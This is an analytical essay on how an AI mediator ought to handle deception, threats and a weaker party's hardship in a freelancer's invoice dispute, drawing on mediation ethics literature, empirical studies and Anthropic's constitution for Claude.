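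The mediator can ask a question without accusing anyone, and it may not have to change the freelancer's estimate of her chance of winning by much. Her reservation value is 6,000 times that estimate, minus 700, so she will refuse 500 once the question raises her estimate from 10% to above 20%. But if her estimate rises only to 40%, she will still accept anything over 1,700, which is less than half her real fallback. A mild question could therefore protect her from the worst offer but leave her open to one that is only slightly better. The company may also answer the question with another lie.

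Slowing the pace gives people time to calm down and check what they have heard. It also hurts whoever is least able to wait, and the company may withdraw its offer in the meantime.

Thirteen of the 21 mediators described using private sessions, in which nobody can contradict a false claim. Nappi (2025) warns in *AI Mediation* that an AI system may also store what someone confides. If one running conversation holds both parties' secrets, a later summary could also reveal one party's secrets to the other, so an operator would do well to keep the sessions technically separate.

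Legal information can be wrong, and an error from a neutral source misleads both sides. Advising someone to see a lawyer is safer but often impractical. A consultation that cost 300 would use up everything the freelancer gains from the hardship settlement. An operator could make the suggestion more useful by linking to free legal help.

A mediator can expose a lie by asking for documents, without asserting anything itself. But to be impartial, it has to ask both sides for proof, and the weaker side often has less. For example, a freelancer who agreed to extra work over the phone may have no documents to upload.

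By declining to draft, the AI avoids writing up a bad agreement, but the parties can still copy the terms into an email and sign that. Unless the mediator explains why it declined, the freelancer may mistake the refusal for a software fault.

Withdrawal may also leave her deceived, and a judge may never learn the reason for it. According to *MEAC Opinions*, a collection of Florida ethics rulings, mediators in the state may not tell the court why they ended a mediation.

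Alerting a human brings in judgment that the AI may lack. Sophie, an interviewee, looks forward to supervising AI-led sessions by reading transcripts and being "summoned only if there's an issue". This works only if the AI recognizes the issue. Alerting a human also raises a confidentiality problem, because under Standard V a mediator should not tell outsiders how the parties behaved. The reviewer therefore has to be part of the service from the start, and the parties have to know this. If the company operates the mediator, the reviewer may well work for the party that told the lie.

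An AI mediator should generally be surer that something is wrong before it makes a stronger move, but it does not have to try every milder move first. A threat to report someone to immigration authorities, for example, justifies halting the negotiation immediately.

### Legal information and legal advice

A mediator who tells the freelancer that nothing in her contract bars a claim may be giving her legal advice. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) addresses this question for lawyers who mediate. They may provide legal information, discuss how each side thinks a court would rule, and give their own opinion on how it is likely to rule. They may not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, or suggest that their role is to protect anyone's legal position. If a party without a lawyer asks for advice, the mediator should explain the mediator's role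 again and recommend that the party find one.

In the invoice dispute, the mediator gives information by saying "a party who relies on a clause normally has to show where it is." Saying "a court would probably find no such clause in this contract" is a prediction, which the opinion also permits. Saying "you should turn down 500" is advice. Anyone who hears the prediction can work out that 500 is too little, so the advice adds almost nothing. The American Bar Association accepts this and allows truthful information even if it "makes it obvious" to the parties whether a deal suits them.

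So the line depends on who draws the conclusion, not on how strongly a remark influences the decision. If the mediator tells a party that a deal is good for her, she may stop looking after her own interests because she thinks the mediator is doing it for her. The mediator may also be wrong about what she wants, as neutralists warn. But the line leaves the freelancer at a disadvantage. The company's lawyer will tell the company what to do, while the freelancer has to work out for herself what the information implies, possibly when she is frightened or confused.

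Opinion 518 applies only to lawyers, and the American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* describes such opinions as advisory, though powerful. The opinion's reasoning applies at least as well to an AI, because it rests on the worry that people take a neutral's word at face value. Operators have another reason for caution because American states restrict who may give legal advice.

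An AI mediator should take more care with predictions than the opinion's permission suggests. A change of ten percentage points in the chance of winning is worth 600 to each side, a tenth of 6,000. If the AI tells both parties that she has a 60% chance when the right figure is 70%, her reservation value falls from 3,500 to 2,900 and the company's from 5,200 to 4,600. The error moves the whole bargaining zone 600 in the company's favour, even though nobody has mentioned a settlement figure.

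Sophie would welcome such forecasts from an AI, because she thinks people overestimate their cases and feels unable to tell them so herself. But in a negotiation described by Lina, another interviewee, an AI suggested a settlement figure that anchored the talks and stalled them. It is better for an AI mediator to rely on statements the parties can check, such as what the contract contains, and to give odds sparingly.

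Practitioners' advice on using AI does not always stop at protecting the process. Timken's *A Guide to AI-Enhanced Mediation* recommends asking the software for a range of neutral options instead of a single verdict, and separating information from advice in anything it drafts. But it also offers a prompt for generating the next three sums a mediator should propose to each side to land within 10% of a projected midpoint, which steers the terms. Aiming for a midpoint is also a poor way to be neutral when one side's position depends on a lie. The simple midpoint between a demand for 6,000 and an offer of 500 is 3,250, which is less than the claimant would get on average by suing.

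### A lie that the mediator learns of in confidence

Suppose the company's manager tells the AI in a private session that there is no such clause, and that the freelancer doesn't know this. Under Standard V, the mediator may not convey what it learned there to anyone, "directly or indirectly", without the manager's consent. *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*, from the dispute-resolution company JAMS, defends such strict secrecy on the ground that it makes candour possible. Without a promise of secrecy, the manager would presumably have kept quiet.

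The mediator also may not help the company deceive the other party. Under Opinion 518, a mediator may accurately pass on ordinary bluffs about a party's limit, but may not suggest that they are true. A false statement about what a contract contains is not an ordinary bluff, so this permission does not clearly cover it. An AI that knows the truth should not repeat the company's claim, even if it attributes the claim to the company. It should also check that its summaries do not present allegations as facts, which can easily happen when it borrows a party's wording.

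Mediators disagree less about lying than about withholding a fact. In Torkin Manes' *When "Don't Tell the Other Side" Creates an Ethical Problem*, a mediator describes a woman suing over her dismissal whose lawyer has told her not to accept a job offer she has received until the mediation is over. The mediator asks whether such a secret can be so fundamental that a mediator should withdraw. Mitchell Hamline's *Mediation Advocacy* (2025), a law school teaching note, considers a claimant who hides a new job after the other side has raised its offer because of her future earnings. It treats the job as a material fact and warns that the silence could amount to fraud. Lawyers have no general duty to volunteer facts to an opponent, but here the claimant's lawyer has a duty to disclose the job because the other side is relying on outdated information.

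Florida's ethics committee has given one of the clearer answers on what the mediator should do. According to Marsee's summary of the committee's opinion, a family mediator who learns that one party has an undisclosed asset cannot reveal it to the other party, but must ordinarily withdraw.

An AI mediator often has better options than that, and may not need the manager's confession at all. If both sides have supplied the contract, the AI can see that the clause is missing and ask the company to produce it without disclosing anything the manager said. But the AI might not have asked if the manager had kept quiet. It can avoid this problem by asking every party, before the private sessions begin, to document any clause they rely on.

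The same precaution helps with mistakes about the law. *Crowdsourcing Mediator Ethics* (Carter, Longtin and colleagues, 2017) presents a hard case from a workshop for mediators at a federal court in New York. A worker is claiming two overlapping kinds of damages for unpaid wages, but a recent decision has ended this double recovery. She tells the mediator privately that she knows this and asks the mediator not to tell the employer, whose lawyer seems unaware of the decision. The slides leave the answer open. Many people who would correct the company's lie to the freelancer will hesitate here, because the correction would help the employer. A mediator who summarizes the law for both sides at the start avoids this choice. If the mediator brings up the decision only after the worker's confession, they are probably using what she said in confidence against her.

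If the lie concerns something that only the company knows, the mediator can go back to the manager and say that it will not pass the statement on and cannot continue unless the company corrects it. The company can then save face by saying it misread the contract. This is worth trying, but it gives the mediator limited leverage. Suppose correcting the statement would lead to a settlement of 3,600. If the mediator withdraws instead, the freelancer may discover the truth and sue, which costs the company 5,200 on average, or she may drop the matter, which costs it nothing. A company that cares only about money and expects no penalty for the lie will correct the statement only if it thinks her chance of finding out is above 69%.

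People can also infer more from a withdrawal when the mediator is an AI following a published policy. Suppose that in 5% of mediations the company confesses a lie to the AI and refuses to correct it, that the AI always withdraws from those, and that it withdraws from 2% of the others for unrelated reasons. A freelancer who knows this can infer from a withdrawal that there is about a 72% chance of such a lie. That would help her, but it comes close to indirectly disclosing what the company said in confidence. The operator could protect the confidence by making withdrawals hard to interpret, but then she couldn't tell that a lie was likely.

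Standard V offers a way around this by letting the parties set their own confidentiality rules. An operator could announce at the start that private sessions are confidential except for admissions that a party has lied about a material fact. The AI would then no longer be promising to keep a fraud secret, but companies would confess less, and it would lose some chances to persuade them to correct the lie. That loss is small when documents can establish the facts, and larger when only a frank conversation would have revealed them.

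Confidentiality can also keep the freelancer from proving the lie in court later, a danger Tetunic discusses in an article on mediator misconduct. The exceptions vary from place to place. The American College of Civil Trial Mediators' *Ethics In ADR* notes that Standard V allows disclosure that the law requires, while Florida's rule also allows disclosure that the law permits.

### How practice departs from training

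The mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed averaged 13.6 years of experience. Sixteen worked in the United States, where training typically takes about 40 hours, and five in the United Arab Emirates. Many of them went beyond what their training covered. Zara, a workplace mediator, sometimes breaks rules "if it feels right" and has done so in front of her boss.

Some of the departures concern screening. Ana, a divorce mediator, may take a case despite signs of domestic violence if the affected person clearly wants to go ahead. Such clients tell her they would rather give up some of their rights than stay married through a long court fight. Leo, Ethan and Sophie also accept cases involving domestic violence or sexual harassment if they think mediation will help the victim. An AI that always stopped when it detected abuse might deny the victim their best way out.

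Other mediators try to influence the outcome as well as the process. Stephen recalled a divorce in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street". He tried to persuade the husband to change his position until the couple reached an agreement Stephen considered fair. Business and small-claims mediators were generally more directive than divorce and workplace mediators, and six of the 21 made recommendations as the parties approached a settlement. Sophie, by contrast, thinks pushing an agreement oversteps her role.

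These are mediators' accounts of their own work, from a small sample that the researchers recruited through directories and referrals. They cannot show whether departing from the rules left the parties better off, and they include neither the wife's nor the husband's view of Stephen's case. They do show that experienced mediators make exceptions to the rules, privately and case by case. An AI's operator would have to decide on many of these exceptions in advance. Ana's practice suggests a more careful rule than an automatic stop. The AI could pause, speak with the threatened party alone, put her in touch with someone outside the mediation, and resume only if she still wants to.

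Experience does not guarantee that a mediator will notice the problem, either. Ivy, another interviewee, thought a half-hour session with a couple had gone quite well until the husband wrote to tell her that his wife was verbally abusive. She says she would not have known otherwise.

### What changes in the invoice dispute

Protecting the process makes a large difference in the deception variant. The AI asks for the clause, the company cannot produce it, and the AI gives both parties the same short explanation of what that means. Once the freelancer understands that her chance of winning is 70%, her reservation value rises from minus 100 to 3,500. The offer of 500 therefore fails, although the AI has not named a figure or told her to refuse.

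If the company then offers 3,600 and she accepts, she is 3,100 better off than with the deceptive settlement, and the company is 3,100 worse off. The company obtained that 3,100 only through the lie, and the mediator would also have corrected a mistake that hurt the company. The correction is therefore not taking a side, though a strict neutralist may object that moving this much money is. The bargain is still a hard one, since she gets only 100 of the 1,700 surplus, but on this position the mediator's job ends once the fraud is corrected.

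The mediator should stop the session, because a question or a cooling-off period would leave the threat in place. Carter and colleagues gave the mediators at their workshop a nearly identical case, in which one side's lawyer threatens to report the other side to the immigration authorities to force a settlement. They quote New York's law on extortion, which covers obtaining property by making people fear that someone will accuse them of a crime or expose a damaging secret. If the threat meets that definition, the mediation is also being used to commit a crime, and Standard VI separately provides for withdrawing from or ending such a mediation.

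An AI that stops the session should say plainly that it is stopping because of the threat and that nobody has agreed to anything. If the company made the threat in the joint session, the AI breaks no confidence by mentioning it. The AI should also point the freelancer towards legal help.

Protecting the process changes little in the hardship variant. She understands the offer, nobody has lied to her, and the company threatens only to let the dispute go to court, so by this position's standards her consent to 1,800 is informed and free. Slowing the pace would hurt her, and withdrawing would cost her the 300 she gains from the deal. Legal information about a faster small-claims procedure might help slightly by improving her fallback, but even a fast court is unlikely to get her the money this week.

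A defender can reply that the mediator did not cause her poverty and cannot cure it, and that the choice between 1,800 now and a lawsuit later is still hers. That reply is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with one reason for wanting informed consent. Nolan-Haley defends informed consent as a way to make mediation fairer and concludes that "fairness is what matters at the end of the day". Here the parties meet every condition of informed consent, and the company still keeps 3,400 of a 3,700 surplus because she cannot pay her rent.

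Stretching the idea of free consent to exclude agreements made under urgent need would require the mediator to decide how much need is too much, since most people who settle a claim for money need the money to some extent. The obvious way to decide is to look at how low the price has fallen.

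## The case for helping the weaker party

On the third view, a mediator should consider the price, because a mediator who conveys the offer of 1,800, explains it to the freelancer and writes up the terms has helped produce the result and shares responsibility for it. Her consent does not remove that responsibility, since she agrees only to avoid missing the rent.

*Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981) is the classic statement of this position. Susskind thought that disputes over dams, power plants and rivers needed a broader test of success than the usual one, which was whether the parties were pleased and the bargain held. In one passage, which closely resembles the hardship variant, a powerful party holds out for what it wants, and the others realize that they can take a small gain or get nothing. Everyone signs, "but with unequal degrees of enthusiasm".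 The wider community learns that powerful interests may squeeze their opponents, and weaker groups have less reason to negotiate next time.

Susskind therefore wanted mediators to build up the weaker parties' ability to bargain. He thought they should probably also refuse disputes in which power is too unequal for a mutually acceptable agreement, and withdraw if a party seeks an unjust one. He admitted that this "may make it difficult to retain the appearance of neutrality" and the parties' trust.

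Much of the argument concerns people who are affected by a negotiation but take no part in it. Susskind examined three settlements, about a river in Washington State, a Massachusetts power plant switching from oil to coal, and a dam near Denver. None of the mediators seemed very concerned about outsiders, such as the Denver residents who might later run short of water. Susskind contrasts these disputes with labour negotiations, where everyone who matters is presumed to take part. The freelancer takes part in her own negotiation, so this part of the argument does not support helping her.

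The worry about precedent applies more directly to her case, especially if the mediator is an AI. If one system handles thousands of invoices, and companies that often use it learn that they can settle for 1,800 instead of 3,600 by waiting until the other party's rent is due, more of them will wait.

### Unequal resources and prejudice

The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to settlement more generally in *Against Settlement* (1984). He compared it to plea bargaining and denied that it merely anticipates what a court would award. He argued that a poorer party may lack the information to predict a trial, or may need money at once and accept less than the judgment is worth today. It may also be unable to pay for the case, and a defendant who knows what a trial would cost the plaintiff can lower its offer by that amount. This last point applies even to the baseline invoice dispute, where the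 cost of suing lowers the minimum the freelancer will accept.

Fiss concedes that money affects trials as well, but a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outside groups to take part. He expects these measures to have only a small effect. He puts more weight on the fact that in bargaining, differences in wealth are accepted as a legitimate part of the process, while a court at least tries to resist them.

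Fiss wanted courts to decide more cases, not mediators to take sides. His argument supports helping the weaker party only if we also assume that most disputes will settle anyway and that, when they do, someone should correct the imbalance between the parties as a judge would. A court decision would also come too late for the freelancer in the hardship variant.

Richard Delgado and colleagues made a parallel argument about prejudice in *Fairness and Formality* (1985). People are less likely to act on their prejudices in a courtroom, where rules of procedure and explicit norms of fairness restrain them, than in an informal meeting, which has fewer such rules and norms. A mediator who cares about a Black or Hispanic party's interests would therefore have to supply some of the protection that a courtroom provides.

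In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, examined compulsory mediation between divorcing parents in California. Mediators commonly asked both parents to focus on the future and set blame aside. Grillo argued that this rule seemed even-handed but could silence a wife with a real grievance, and that mediators often treated a woman's anger as an obstacle. A woman who put relationships first might also concede more than a husband who bargained for himself. Grillo objected most to making mediation compulsory. Defenders of compulsory mediation replied that courts should try to correct these faults before abandoning it.

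### Small claims in New Mexico

The best-known test of these worries is LaFree and Rack's *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996), which studied claims of up to $5,000 in Albuquerque in 1990–91. Judges decided some cases. The researchers drew the others at random, and the court invited the parties to mediate. Pairs of volunteer mediators ran the sessions. They had at least 40 hours of training and were told not to give opinions on settlements or likely court results. For each case, LaFree and Rack divided the amount paid by the amount claimed.

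Their main analysis covered 306 court cases and 153 mediated ones. Claimants recovered 65% of their claims on average in court and 61% in mediation, which is not a significant difference. But the averages for different groups of claimants were further apart. ("Anglo" is the study's term for non-Hispanic white people, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.)

| Claimants | Share of claim recovered in court | Share recovered in mediation |
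|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 74% | 71% |
| Anglo women | 60% | 69% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% |

Some of these gaps arose because the groups brought different kinds of cases. Anglo men were more likely to be experienced claimants, such as debt collectors, and to have lawyers. Once LaFree and Rack adjusted for such factors, no significant ethnic or gender gap remained in court. In mediation, minority men still recovered about 20 percentage points less than Anglo men. Minority women recovered about 15 points less, but that difference could have been due to chance.

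The mediators' ethnicity seemed to matter. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants recovered 72% and minority claimants 37%. With two minority mediators, the figures were 61% and 50%, and the gap was no longer significant. In one vandalism case, the Anglo neighbours had already admitted most of the damage, but the two Anglo mediators described the Hispanic claimant as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

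Only 18 minority claimants in these comparisons had two Anglo mediators, and only 16 had two minority mediators. LaFree and Rack also had to leave out mediations that failed or that ended in something other than money, such as a repair. Minority claimants accepted non-monetary settlements about twice as often as Anglo claimants, and were more satisfied with them than with cash settlements. One jeweller who took a non-monetary settlement over a damaged belt buckle said she was not happy with it but was also "very satisfied". So a smaller payment is not always a worse outcome for the person who accepts it.

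The study gives Delgado some support but fits poorly with Fiss's argument. Having a lawyer raised a claimant's recovery by 28 percentage points in court and by 4 points in mediation, and the mediation effect was not statistically significant. In Albuquerque at least, experience and legal help made more difference in court than in mediation. The results also don't show that mediation disadvantaged Anglo women, although small claims are a poor test of what Grillo said about divorce.

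LaFree and Rack concluded that mediators may neglect power imbalances in the name of neutrality, and should learn to confront a party who refuses to compromise. One could draw nearly the opposite lesson, because if mediators told to give no opinions still treated some claimants as less deserving, letting mediators press for terms they consider fair would give the same prejudices more influence.

Later evidence does not settle the question. *Minorities, Mediation, and Method* (2008) summarizes law students' reports on more than 125 cases with minority parties or mediators, and describes "a view from the middle ground". Such reports cannot replace a second matched comparison of payments in court and in mediation. The Albuquerque data are 35 years old and come from one city.

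### Balancing, steering and advocacy

"Helping the weaker party" can mean improving that party's ability to negotiate, pressing for better terms, or openly taking their side. Each faces different objections.

Balancing leaves the terms to the parties. An AI mediator could help the freelancer set out her case, explain what an offer implies and ask what she will do if the talks fail. It could offer the same help to the company, which needs it less. Susskind would go further and use public money to pay for technical experts and representatives for disadvantaged groups. This kind of help is close to protecting the process, and it works best when the weaker party lacks skill or information.

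In the hardship variant she lacks cash. If a lender would tide her over until the trial at a cost of 200, her reservation value would rise from 1,500 to about 3,300, and she would reject the offer of 1,800. A mediator can tell both parties that such loans exist, but no amount of coaching would have the same effect.

This limit is clearer in eviction mediation. A tenant who is two months behind on the rent and has no legal defence may lose her home however well the mediator runs the session. The mediator can help arrange a payment plan or a later moving date, and a settlement may keep an eviction off the record that future landlords check. But the mediator cannot pay the arrears or advise her on a counterclaim, and the landlord may prefer to go to court anyway, particularly if it expects her not to turn up. Evictions made up about 40% of the Albuquerque court's civil cases, but LaFree and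 Rack excluded them, partly because they rarely went to mediation. Their study therefore leaves out some of the most unequal disputes.

Rent assistance, lawyers and rules about eviction filings can strengthen the tenant's position before mediation starts. In Philadelphia, for example, landlords must tell tenants about the city's mediation programme before filing for eviction. Landlords also seem more willing to mediate when tenants have access to a lawyer, presumably because they can no longer count on an easy win in court. Improving the weaker side's options if talks fail can therefore make the stronger side more willing to negotiate.

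Steering means that the mediator presses for particular terms, such as by telling the company that 1,800 is too little and proposing 3,350. This can help someone when nobody can improve their fallback in time. It also exposes the company to a kind of deception. Suppose the company's manager, believing that the mediator has no preference about the terms, admits in a private session that the company would pay up to 5,200. If the mediator uses this to push for 5,000, it gains an advantage by letting the company misunderstand its role.

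An open advocate avoids that problem, because the company knows to guard its secrets from them. In *Beyond Neutrality* (2004), the mediator Bernard Mayer argued that the profession had tied itself too closely to the neutral role. Many people in a conflict want an ally more than a neutral, and Mayer thought that practitioners should also work as advocates, coaches and advisers. This is a good reason to offer the freelancer an advocate, but not for the mediator to become one halfway through, after hearing both sides' confidences.

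### Whether the stronger party will leave

The main practical objection to steering is that the stronger party will refuse to mediate. Suppose mediation costs the company 300 and the mediator presses for a settlement of 5,000. Settling would cost the company 5,300 in total, while going to court would cost it 5,200 on average, so it refuses to mediate. The freelancer then has to sue and gets 3,500 on average, roughly 850 less than an even split would have brought her.

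The company would pay at most 4,900 through voluntary mediation, and the mediator may not know that limit. If the company privately puts her chance of winning at 60%, it expects court to cost 4,600 and will pay no more than 4,300 through mediation. An even-handed proposal of 4,350 would then be enough to make it leave.

However, 4,350 is a generous estimate of what she would get from a mediator who does not steer. In the baseline case the company offers 3,600, so a walkout may cost her only 100. Suppose the mediator presses for 4,800, and the company either pays it or leaves. On average, she does better than a certain 3,600 unless the chance of a walkout is above 92%, but she does better than a certain 4,350 only if that chance is below 35%. The objection is therefore much weaker against a mediator who intervenes in a very hard bargain than against one who tries to improve on a fair one.

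It becomes stronger again in the hardship variant, because the company can avoid both court and mediation by offering her 1,800 by email. If it expects her to accept, it will pay 300 for mediation only if that leads to a settlement below 1,500, which she would refuse. A company that knows how badly she needs the money therefore has no financial reason to enter mediation unless direct talks have failed.

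A court can remove part of the problem by ordering the parties to mediate. The company must then spend the 300 whether or not it settles, so it compares 5,000 with 5,200 and should accept 5,000. Susskind favoured attaching mediators to courts and public agencies, mainly so that someone could hold the mediators to their duties. But a court can order mediation only after the freelancer has sued, which may be too late to pay the rent. Grillo's objection to compulsion also applies, because the weaker party cannot leave either. A mediator with a court's backing and a view about the right price also comes close to what Stulberg feared in his reply to Susskind.

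An operator could also announce in advance that its AI will not draft any settlement worth less than the claimant could expect from a trial after costs. For the freelancer, that minimum is 3,500, even when she is desperate. A company that accepts the rule cannot fairly complain that it was deceived, and if direct talks have failed, it still saves money by paying 3,500 plus the 300.

Companies that hope to profit from a claimant's need will stay away, while those willing to pay more will join. Some claimants may also pretend to be weaker than they are if the rule rewards it. The rule would probably work better as a term in the original contract, which both sides sign before they know whether there will be a dispute. A freelance marketplace could require it of every client, so that no company could opt out after learning that a freelancer was short of money.

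### When a biased mediator is more credible

Some theorists argue that a mediator can be effective without being neutral. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) presents a mathematical model of international mediation in which only a biased mediator can persuade a party to make a concession. The model concerns "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, so listeners need some other reason to believe them.

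Two states are bargaining over something they both want. The first is content with the status quo but does not know whether the second would rather fight than accept it. The first state makes one offer, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. Before the offer, a mediator receives an imperfect hint about the second state's willingness to fight, and can report it truthfully or lie.

A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to warn the first state that the second will fight, whatever the evidence suggests. If the first state believed the warning, it would offer more, which would make war less likely. The first state understands this, so it ignores the warning. A mediator who shares the first state's wish to give up as little as possible would sometimes say that no large concession is needed, so the first state can believe that mediator when it says a large concession is necessary.

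In the example Kydd uses to illustrate the model, the hint is right 60% of the time. Suppose it indicates that the second state will probably not fight. According to the model's equations, an honest report leads the first state to offer 50% of what is in dispute, with a 20% chance of war. If the mediator lies, the offer rises to about 58% and the chance of war falls to about 3%. When war costs the mediator as much as it costs the first state, the mediator will tell the truth only if it cares about the terms at least 78% as much as that state does. If it cares much more about the terms than the state does, it will hide a real danger of war to prevent a concession.

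Kydd's examples come from two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state Alexander Haig, who admitted sympathizing with the British, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Russia's known sympathy for Serbia made the warning believable, but two cases that differ in many other ways cannot establish this.

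The result supports the case for bias, but not for bias towards the weaker party. To get the freelancer more than 3,600, a mediator has to persuade the company that she would rather sue. The company would believe this from a mediator that favours the company, but discount it from one that favours her. The freelancer would believe a mediator that favours her, even when it tells her to give way. Kydd predicts that biased mediators succeed by getting larger concessions from the side they favour. He cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states challenging the status quo did worse if they were allied with the mediator.

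The model's assumptions fit private disputes poorly in several ways:

- The first state cannot check what the mediator tells it. In the invoice dispute, a mediator can point to the contract or to past judgments, and its leanings matter less if the evidence is there to read.
- The game happens once, so a mediator loses nothing later by lying. An AI mediator with thousands of cases could lose its reputation, and an operator can test whether it lies.
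- The mediator has its own information about the other side, as a government might from its intelligence services. A private mediator learns most of what it knows from the parties, who may bluff, and often in confidence.
- The parties know which way the mediator leans. A company dealing with an AI may have no idea, and neither may the operator.
- Both states are already in the mediation. A freelancer offered a mediator who openly favours the company might sensibly decline.

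Kydd also models only one part of mediation, informing a party about its opponent's resolve. Helping people find terms they had not thought of does not obviously require bias.

### An AI that starts to give advice

A small study of student teams suggests that an AI may have particular trouble switching from neutral mediator to adviser. For *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an AI mediator called Spritz for the chat service Discord. Twelve students, in teams of three, played technical, business and design roles and had 15 minutes to divide ten resource points between competing priorities. When Spritz detected a disagreement, it questioned each student privately and then gave the team an anonymous summary. The students then discussed the experience in a 30-minute workshop.

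The students generally saw Spritz as neutral while it organized their views, and some found it easier to concede to an AI than to a teammate. When they imagined a future version, translating one field's jargon for another still seemed compatible with neutrality, but giving strategic advice or challenging the team's views seemed less so, because the AI would have to judge between options. One student said that an AI should not have "subjectivity", because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. Another expected that a deadlocked team would dismiss the AI's judgment as "not understanding the situation".

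Cheng and colleagues did not build or test these advising and challenging roles. Their students had nothing at stake, and the scenario gave no team member power over the others. The study shows what a dozen people thought about neutrality, but not whether a company would leave a real mediation when the AI began to advise. Still, the students' doubts apply more strongly to a company that is about to lose money because of the AI's advice.

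One of the students also said that Spritz's private questions had strengthened her arguments. An AI can therefore offset a difference in the parties' skills without seeming to take a side, at least if it questions everyone. The parties have a harder time judging whether the AI has stayed balanced, since neither can see how much help the other received.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that an AI make clear when it is summarizing, translating, advising or challenging, and explain the basis for any advice. They also want people to be able to review or withhold what it passes on from a private conversation. In the invoice dispute, the AI would have to announce any change of role before the private sessions, because a company that had already told it about the 5,200 would learn too late that the AI was going to recommend terms.

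## The case that the duty depends on whom the AI serves

The company could not make that complaint about an AI that the freelancer had hired to advise her, because the company would have known whose side the AI was on and would not have shared the figure. On the fourth view, this is why no single rule about exploitation applies to every AI. A mediator, the freelancer's negotiation assistant and the company's assistant have different duties because they have taken on different roles.

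The view is based on how people already treat lawyers. The freelancer's lawyer may push for as much money as possible, hide her need for cash and tell her to turn down an offer. A mediator who did the same would be cheating the company. People decide what to reveal and how carefully to check what they hear based on the other person's role, so someone who takes on one role and acts in another abuses their trust.

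Partisan advisers can also be defended in their own right. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried compared a lawyer to a friend, who may put one person's interests ahead of other people's. Someone facing a stronger opponent needs at least one adviser who is not also weighing the opponent's interests. But the philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a professional role cannot by itself make it right to wrong someone; a lie told by an advocate is still a lie. Defenders of role-based duties can accept this by setting a minimum standard that no AI, whoever it serves, should lie about a material fact or help with a threat. The remaining disagreement is about how demanding that standard should be.

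### Four roles in the invoice dispute

An AI that both parties appoint has two principals who want opposite things, so it should act only on instructions they share. They can ask for a mediator who says nothing about the price, or for one who tells them what a court would probably award. They could even agree that no settlement may fall below 3,500. Stulberg and Susskind could both be right if each is describing a different kind of appointment. If the parties have agreed on no such instructions, protecting the process is a sensible default, since neither side knows at the start which of them will be misled. In the hardship variant, this AI writes up the deal at 1,800.

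The freelancer's assistant may do things that a mediator may not, such as telling her flatly to refuse 500. In the hardship variant, the company offers 1,800 because it knows that she needs cash this week, and her assistant can help her most by keeping quiet about that need. If it handles the talks from the start and never mentions the rent, the company will take her limit to be 3,500 and may well offer 3,600, as in the baseline case, which is 1,800 more than she would otherwise be offered.

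The company's assistant is the hardest case for the role-based view. It may offer 3,600 and decline to reveal that the company would pay up to 5,200. It must not tell the freelancer that a clause bars her claim or pass on the immigration threat, because both fall below the floor. The hardship offer of 1,800 does not fall below it. A human negotiator could make that offer for an employer, and on this view the AI may too, even if the price is exploitative by Wertheimer's market test. The AI can still tell the manager in private that the offer looks harsh and that the freelancer may refuse to work for the company again. An adviser owes its principal that candour, and it may occasionally lead to a better offer.

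The fourth role is a mediator that a platform runs and the company pays for. Its title implies that it is neutral, but its funding suggests that it serves the company. On the role-based view, the AI's duty depends on what the platform has told the parties. If the platform calls the AI a mediator, the freelancer will confide in it as she would in a neutral mediator, and she is entitled to have it act as one, whoever pays. A platform that wants the AI to save the company money has to call it the company's representative before she types anything.

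### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products, in roughly descending order of trust. Anyone else in a conversation, including the other side in a negotiation, is a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". The same holds if the other side's negotiator is another copy of Claude. Each copy works for its own principal, and neither has to follow the other's instructions.

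Under the constitution's honesty standard, Claude should not tell even white lies and should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may decline to share what it knows. This appears to rule out bluffs that human negotiators consider normal. A Claude model working for the freelancer could refuse to discuss her limit, but it could not bluff by saying that she will never go below 4,500. The constitution makes an exception for statements that both speakers know are not sincere, such as lines in a role-play. This exception does not seem to cover bluffing, even though everyone expects it, because a bluff only works if the other side might believe it.

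These honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts. If the manager asks Claude to draft a letter that the manager will sign, the constitution's rules about avoiding harm apply instead. Claude must weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, and how vulnerable the recipient may be. It should refuse to write a letter that invents a contract clause, because the letter could cost the freelancer 3,000. It might agree to write one saying that the company cannot possibly pay more than 3,600, although Claude could not tell her that directly.

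Users get more protection than counterparties do. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look for help elsewhere, and should not manipulate them with false urgency or threats, or withhold information in ways that damage their interests.

The freelancer's protection therefore depends on how the company sets up the software. If she types into a chatbot on the company's website, she is a user. If the manager is the user and Claude receives her emails as documents, she is a non-principal. Suppose she has wrongly decided, without anyone lying to her, that her claim is hopeless. On the website, Claude would arguably be withholding information in a way that damages her interests if it let her settle for 500. By email, it has no clear duty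 to correct her, so the company's setup could cost her 3,000.

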